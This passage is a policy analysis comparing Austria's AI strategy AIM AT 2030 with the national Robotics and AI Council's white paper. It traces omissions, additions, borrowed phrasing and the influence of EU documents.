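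Robotics appears alongside AI in the white paper's title but not in the strategy's. The government's definition of AI still includes robots, and BMK suggested autonomous robotics as one of the subjects for new research programmes. The annex describes robots that weed fields, sow and harvest, presenting them as equipment that makes an industry more efficient. This account leaves out the council's interest in how people behave around robots.

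### What is missing

Neither BMK's main volume nor the annex discusses social robots or emotional attachment to machines. The government worried about manipulation by people who tamper with AI systems or spread deepfakes, not by machines that exploit their users' affection. The gap is most noticeable in the annex's chapter on education, where BMK recommended "virtual learning companions", chatbots that encourage pupils with reminders and present exercises in the style of a conversation. BMK asked for critical reflection on possible effects, with data protection as its example, and for research on whether the tools work. The council, which had listed one-sided emotional bonds with machines among its risks, would probably have asked how such a companion affects a child's relationships with teachers and classmates.

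The strategy also omits the council's proposal on criminal law. It does not mention that a company might need to answer in court for what its autonomous system did when no individual was at fault. Crime appears mainly as cybercrime, and the government wanted to examine ways of using AI to fight it. Legal personality for robots is missing too, but this is a much smaller omission because the council had said that the question could wait.

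AIM AT 2030 does not answer the council's question of how society should support people who remain outside paid work altogether. It does say that social security, workers' rights and health must come first when employers introduce AI, but that passage is about the design of workplaces. The government also promised to work with the social partners (the organisations that represent employers and employees) to strengthen dialogue between companies and their staff. For people who lose their jobs, the strategy mentions retraining and other labour-market measures. The government also hoped that AI would open better jobs to people with disabilities.

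All the missing subjects except legal personality concern harm that could remain even if an AI system worked as intended and complied with technical standards. The government's approach to trust relied heavily on standards and European product rules, so it was poorly suited to such harms.

### What the government added

Climate protection is the largest addition. The council had mentioned cleaner production and ecological consequences, but had not made climate policy a field of its own. BMK classes eight of the eleven fields in the annex as serving climate protection, including energy, transport, construction and space. The government promised that the next version of the strategy would present a master plan for the most promising uses of AI against climate change. The ministries later replaced that revision with a supplement.

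BMK said much less about the electricity that AI itself uses, though it did ask that the possible computing cluster be highly energy-efficient. FORWIT and the new AI advisory board reminded the next government in their 2024 recommendations to take AI's power demand into account.

The government also turned the council's short passage on public data into a full chapter. It promised to press ahead with a common data space, where organisations can combine and use data under shared standards. Ministries would aim to draw up their own data strategies that state which data they could release and on what conditions. BMK noted that many companies hold large amounts of useful data but fear giving away trade secrets, and the government promised to examine a legal and technical framework for sharing. The government went further on health data, the council's own example, and said in the annex that it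 would link data for statistics and research, subject to data protection.

The white paper has no counterpart to the strategy's chapter on public administration. Officials were already testing AI for checking applications, and the government wanted to find out which other procedures were suitable. It promised structures for writing guidelines that respect fundamental rights. BMK also called for "red lines" that the state must not cross, but it did not specify any or include them in the list of measures. One of the strategy's firmest commitments is that the government "will require" suppliers to meet the criteria for trustworthy AI when public bodies buy AI. The 2018 goal of introducing AI into police work had been narrowed to the promise on cybercrime.

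Two further additions would help consumers directly. The government said it would push for compulsory labelling, so that people can always tell when an AI system is in use. Part of this is now law, because the AI Act generally requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The government also promised to examine the idea of an AI ombuds office, but didn't describe its powers. Such an office might have given people somewhere to complain about automated decisions, which the council's transparency proposals and auditing tools would not have done.

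## How much of the likeness comes from the council, and how much from the European Union?

The strategy could resemble the council's work either because the government used that work or because both drew on a third text. The obvious common source is the European Commission's communication on AI of April 2018. The council drew on it openly, and the ministers named it alongside the white paper as a basis for the strategy. An idea that the council and the government share may therefore have reached the government without the council's help. An open citation or an unusual phrase with no obvious European origin is better evidence of borrowing from the council than similar content is.

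### Where the government named the council

BMK cited the white paper twice in the strategy's main volume. The first citation is in the definition of AI, which gives "autonomous cognitive systems" as an example of how to describe AI systems, a term BMK did not use again. The core of the definition, that AI systems analyse their environment and act autonomously to reach certain goals, closely follows the Commission's definition, which the council had quoted. The ministries also had the Commission's definition from another source, because Prem and Ruhland adapted it in their study for the BMVIT. An endnote in the white paper traces even the council's own term to an EU research programme of 2002 and a planning document of the US Department of Defense. The citation shows that the drafters knew the white paper, but the council contributed little to the definition.

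In the second citation, in the chapter on ethics, BMK gave the council more credit, writing that it had laid foundations for the national discussion of ethical principles for AI. BMK did not say what those foundations were, and it took the principles themselves from the EU expert group.

The council does not appear in the two ministers' forewords, the epilogue or any of the 64 measures. The white paper is cited in the first of 31 endnotes, which gives its year as 2019 instead of 2018. Twelve of the notes cite documents from the Commission, its expert group or the European Parliament. BMK was not careful with these notes. For instance, it credited the EU expert group with the point that AI could open better jobs to people with disabilities, but the note cites the OECD's principles. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence that the drafters did not borrow something.

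### The "großer Wurf"

The strongest sign of uncredited borrowing is in the passage on revising the strategy. The council had written that it made no sense to attempt an all-encompassing strategy, a "großer Wurf" (grand design), and recommended an incremental one instead. BMK wrote that the government saw its strategy as agile, not as a singular and final "großer Wurf". Both put the phrase in quotation marks and preceded it with the same argument, that the technology changes too fast for anyone to plan far ahead.

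The phrase is common in German political writing and would prove little by itself. But it occurs at the same point in the same argument, and the text's drafters had certainly seen the white paper, so coincidence is unlikely, though possible.

The phrase did not come from the 2018 cabinet paper, in which BMVIT and BMDW wanted measures set in a "long-term strategic framework" and did not mention later revisions. In 2021, BMK repeated the long-term framework wording, then immediately asked how anyone could plan for a future that changes during the planning. The drafters had apparently added the council's doubts to the ministers' original plan. In the 2021 cabinet paper, published by the Bundeskanzleramt, the two ministries called the strategy a "first version".

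It is unclear how the idea reached the strategy. The drafters may have taken it directly from the white paper, or the working groups may have included it in their 2019 results, on which the ministries based the final text. The Commission updated its own coordinated plan on AI in 2021, which may have made regular revision seem normal, but this does not explain the shared phrase.

### The mandate's wording on harm

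A second phrase appears in three documents. The council's mandate, printed at the front of the white paper, called for measures to recognise possible dangers and disadvantages of robots and AI in time, and to cushion or prevent them. In the 2018 cabinet paper, the ministers made this a goal of the strategy, keeping almost the whole sentence but replacing "disadvantages" with "Fehlentwicklungen" (undesirable developments) and leaving out robots. In 2021 BMK wrote that the government wanted to recognise, cushion and prevent "risks and Fehlentwicklungen" in time. The mandate does not contain the word "Fehlentwicklungen", so the strategy's wording probably comes from the cabinet paper.

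The ministers also reused the mandate's clause on laws for the safe use of the technology. The mandate refers to the "Nutzung von RAS und KI", the use of robots, autonomous systems and AI. The cabinet paper has "Nutzung KI", which is ungrammatical in German, so somebody evidently copied the mandate's wording and deleted "von RAS und". Robotics therefore began to disappear from the strategy's goals in November 2018, almost three years before the cabinet adopted the final text.

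This is clear evidence of copying, but not of the council's influence. The white paper does not say who wrote the mandate. Technology ministry officials probably did, since the ministry set up the council, although the council's members may have helped. If the officials wrote it, the ministry was reusing its own words. The council did adopt the language, recommending suitable measures to "prevent or cushion" the risks it had identified.

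The phrase also changed function. In the mandate and the cabinet paper, developing measures against harm was a separate task, whereas BMK presented preventing harm as a result of the legal framework that the government would create and keep evaluating. This fits the strategy's general reliance on law and standards.

### Aims that both took from the Commission

The council listed the aims of the Commission's 2018 communication, which were to promote technological and industrial capacity and spread AI throughout the economy, to prepare for social and economic change, and to ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. It said that Austria could adopt these aims "without restriction". BMK listed the same aims in the same order.

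This close similarity is almost no evidence of the council's influence, because the ministries had the Commission's text too. A small difference in framing suggests that they used it directly. The council had proposed the aims as goals for Austria, whereas BMK described how Austria would contribute to Europe's industrial capacity, the spread of AI in the European economy and a European legal framework.

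### What the ministries took from themselves

Some of the strategy comes from neither the council nor the EU. The introduction's passage on the risks of AI follows the 2018 cabinet paper almost word for word. It lists upheaval in the labour market, manipulated public opinion, discrimination through faulty data, automated disinformation, and AI-supported hacking and phishing. BMK added little except the word "deepfakes" and references to human rights and freedom of expression.

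The council's own list of risks was quite different and included one-sided emotional bonds with machines, new kinds of mental strain in highly automated workplaces, and damage to people's self-esteem when machines take over what they are good at. The drafters started from the ministers' list, so they could leave these subjects out without rejecting them.

In this passage, the drafters copied most of a paragraph from the cabinet paper, whereas the strategy uses only short phrases of the council's wording. The council may still have had a larger influence on the ideas than on the wording, because the experts in the working groups could have passed its ideas on in other words.

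### The European framework

BMK wrote that the strategy closely follows the two cornerstones of European AI policy, an "ecosystem of trust" and an "ecosystem of excellence". These correspond to the strategy's two main parts, "Trustworthy AI" and "AI ecosystem". The Commission set out this two-part approach in its white paper on AI in early 2020, more than a year after the council published its advice, so the strategy's basic structure cannot come from the council.

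The table shows which sources BMK named for subjects that the council had also raised.

| Subject | Source or model named by BMK |
|---|---|
| National debate on ethics | The council |
| Ethical requirements for AI | The EU expert group's guidelines |
| Review of existing law | The EU's coordinated plan, the EU expert group, the OECD and the Council of Europe |
| Certification | The Commission's draft AI regulation |
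| Observing how AI changes work | The OECD's and the EU's AI observatories |
| Revising the strategy in steps | None |

The EU expert group's influence is clearest in the chapter on trustworthy AI. BMK adopted the group's three requirements, that AI must be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. It also listed aspects such as transparency, data protection, human oversight and the ability to check a system. Several of these overlap with the council's principles. But the council wrote its white paper before the group's guidelines existed, since in an endnote it still expected a draft by the end of 2018.

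The EU guidelines may also explain why the council's principle on responsibility became narrower in the strategy. BMK wrote instead about human oversight and the priority of human action, which it listed among the important aspects of trustworthy AI under those guidelines.

The government left most of the work on certification to the EU's draft regulation of April 2021, which relied on harmonised European standards to turn its legal requirements into technical ones. BMK expected the strategy to need changes as the draft was negotiated, and said that the strategy's goals would guide Austria's position in the negotiations.

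But the council had itself advised following the EU. It had recommended close coordination with the Commission on regulation and strong links with the EU expert group, and a note in the margin of the white paper places the work on certification and auditing tools at European level. The government did what the council wanted in these areas, but it would probably have done so anyway. In its coordinated plan, the EU had asked member states to carry out the plan's measures nationally, and an EU regulation would bind Austria whatever its advisers thought.

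### Two people in both groups

The council may also have influenced the strategy indirectly, through Köszegi and Coeckelbergh, who also belonged to the EU expert group. The council saw it as its job to exchange information with European expert bodies and to help the Austrian government contribute actively to European AI policy. If the two members brought the council's ideas into the guidelines, some of what looks like European influence on the strategy came partly from the council.

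The two were certainly members of the expert group, but it is unclear how much they influenced the guidelines. BMK noted that the group had drawn up the guidelines "with the participation of Austria", which presumably refers to them, perhaps among others, but it did not name them or attribute any part of the guidelines to them. In such a large group, they could have written an important passage or lost most of the arguments. Establishing their influence would require drafts, minutes or accounts by other participants.

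Even a clear similarity between the white paper and the guidelines would be hard to interpret. Köszegi and Coeckelbergh could have carried ideas from the expert group back to the council while it was writing. But they were also established researchers and could have brought their own views to both bodies. The council's recommendation of explainable AI, for example, refers to a debate already under way among experts elsewhere.

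### Outside judgements

There is no known outside assessment of the council's influence on the strategy, and no former member is known to have claimed or denied such influence. The closest to an official assessment is BMK's remark about foundations for the national discussion, but BMK was the ministry that had set up the council. In 2018, the members modestly described the white paper as a first impulse for a strategy.

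Critics have focused on the strategy's contents, above all the lack of binding funding that APA-Science reported. The two ministers defended it by pointing to existing funding programmes and to a planned technical university in Upper Austria, which would receive new money and attract researchers from abroad. The OECD later confirmed that the strategy has no budget of its own. Each ministry pays for its own measures, and none of the money came from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility.

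This criticism is of little use for measuring the council's influence, because the council had named no sum against which to judge the result.

Schramböck also rejected the fear that AI would destroy jobs and predicted that total employment would rise. The council had been more cautious. It considered the effects on work still unclear and noted that forecasts ranged from large losses to gains.

In 2024, FORWIT and the AI advisory board called for a complete revision of the strategy, but they did not blame the council for its defects. Their demand suggests that the government kept the council's idea that the strategy should stay open to revision, but did not revise it enough to keep up with the technology.
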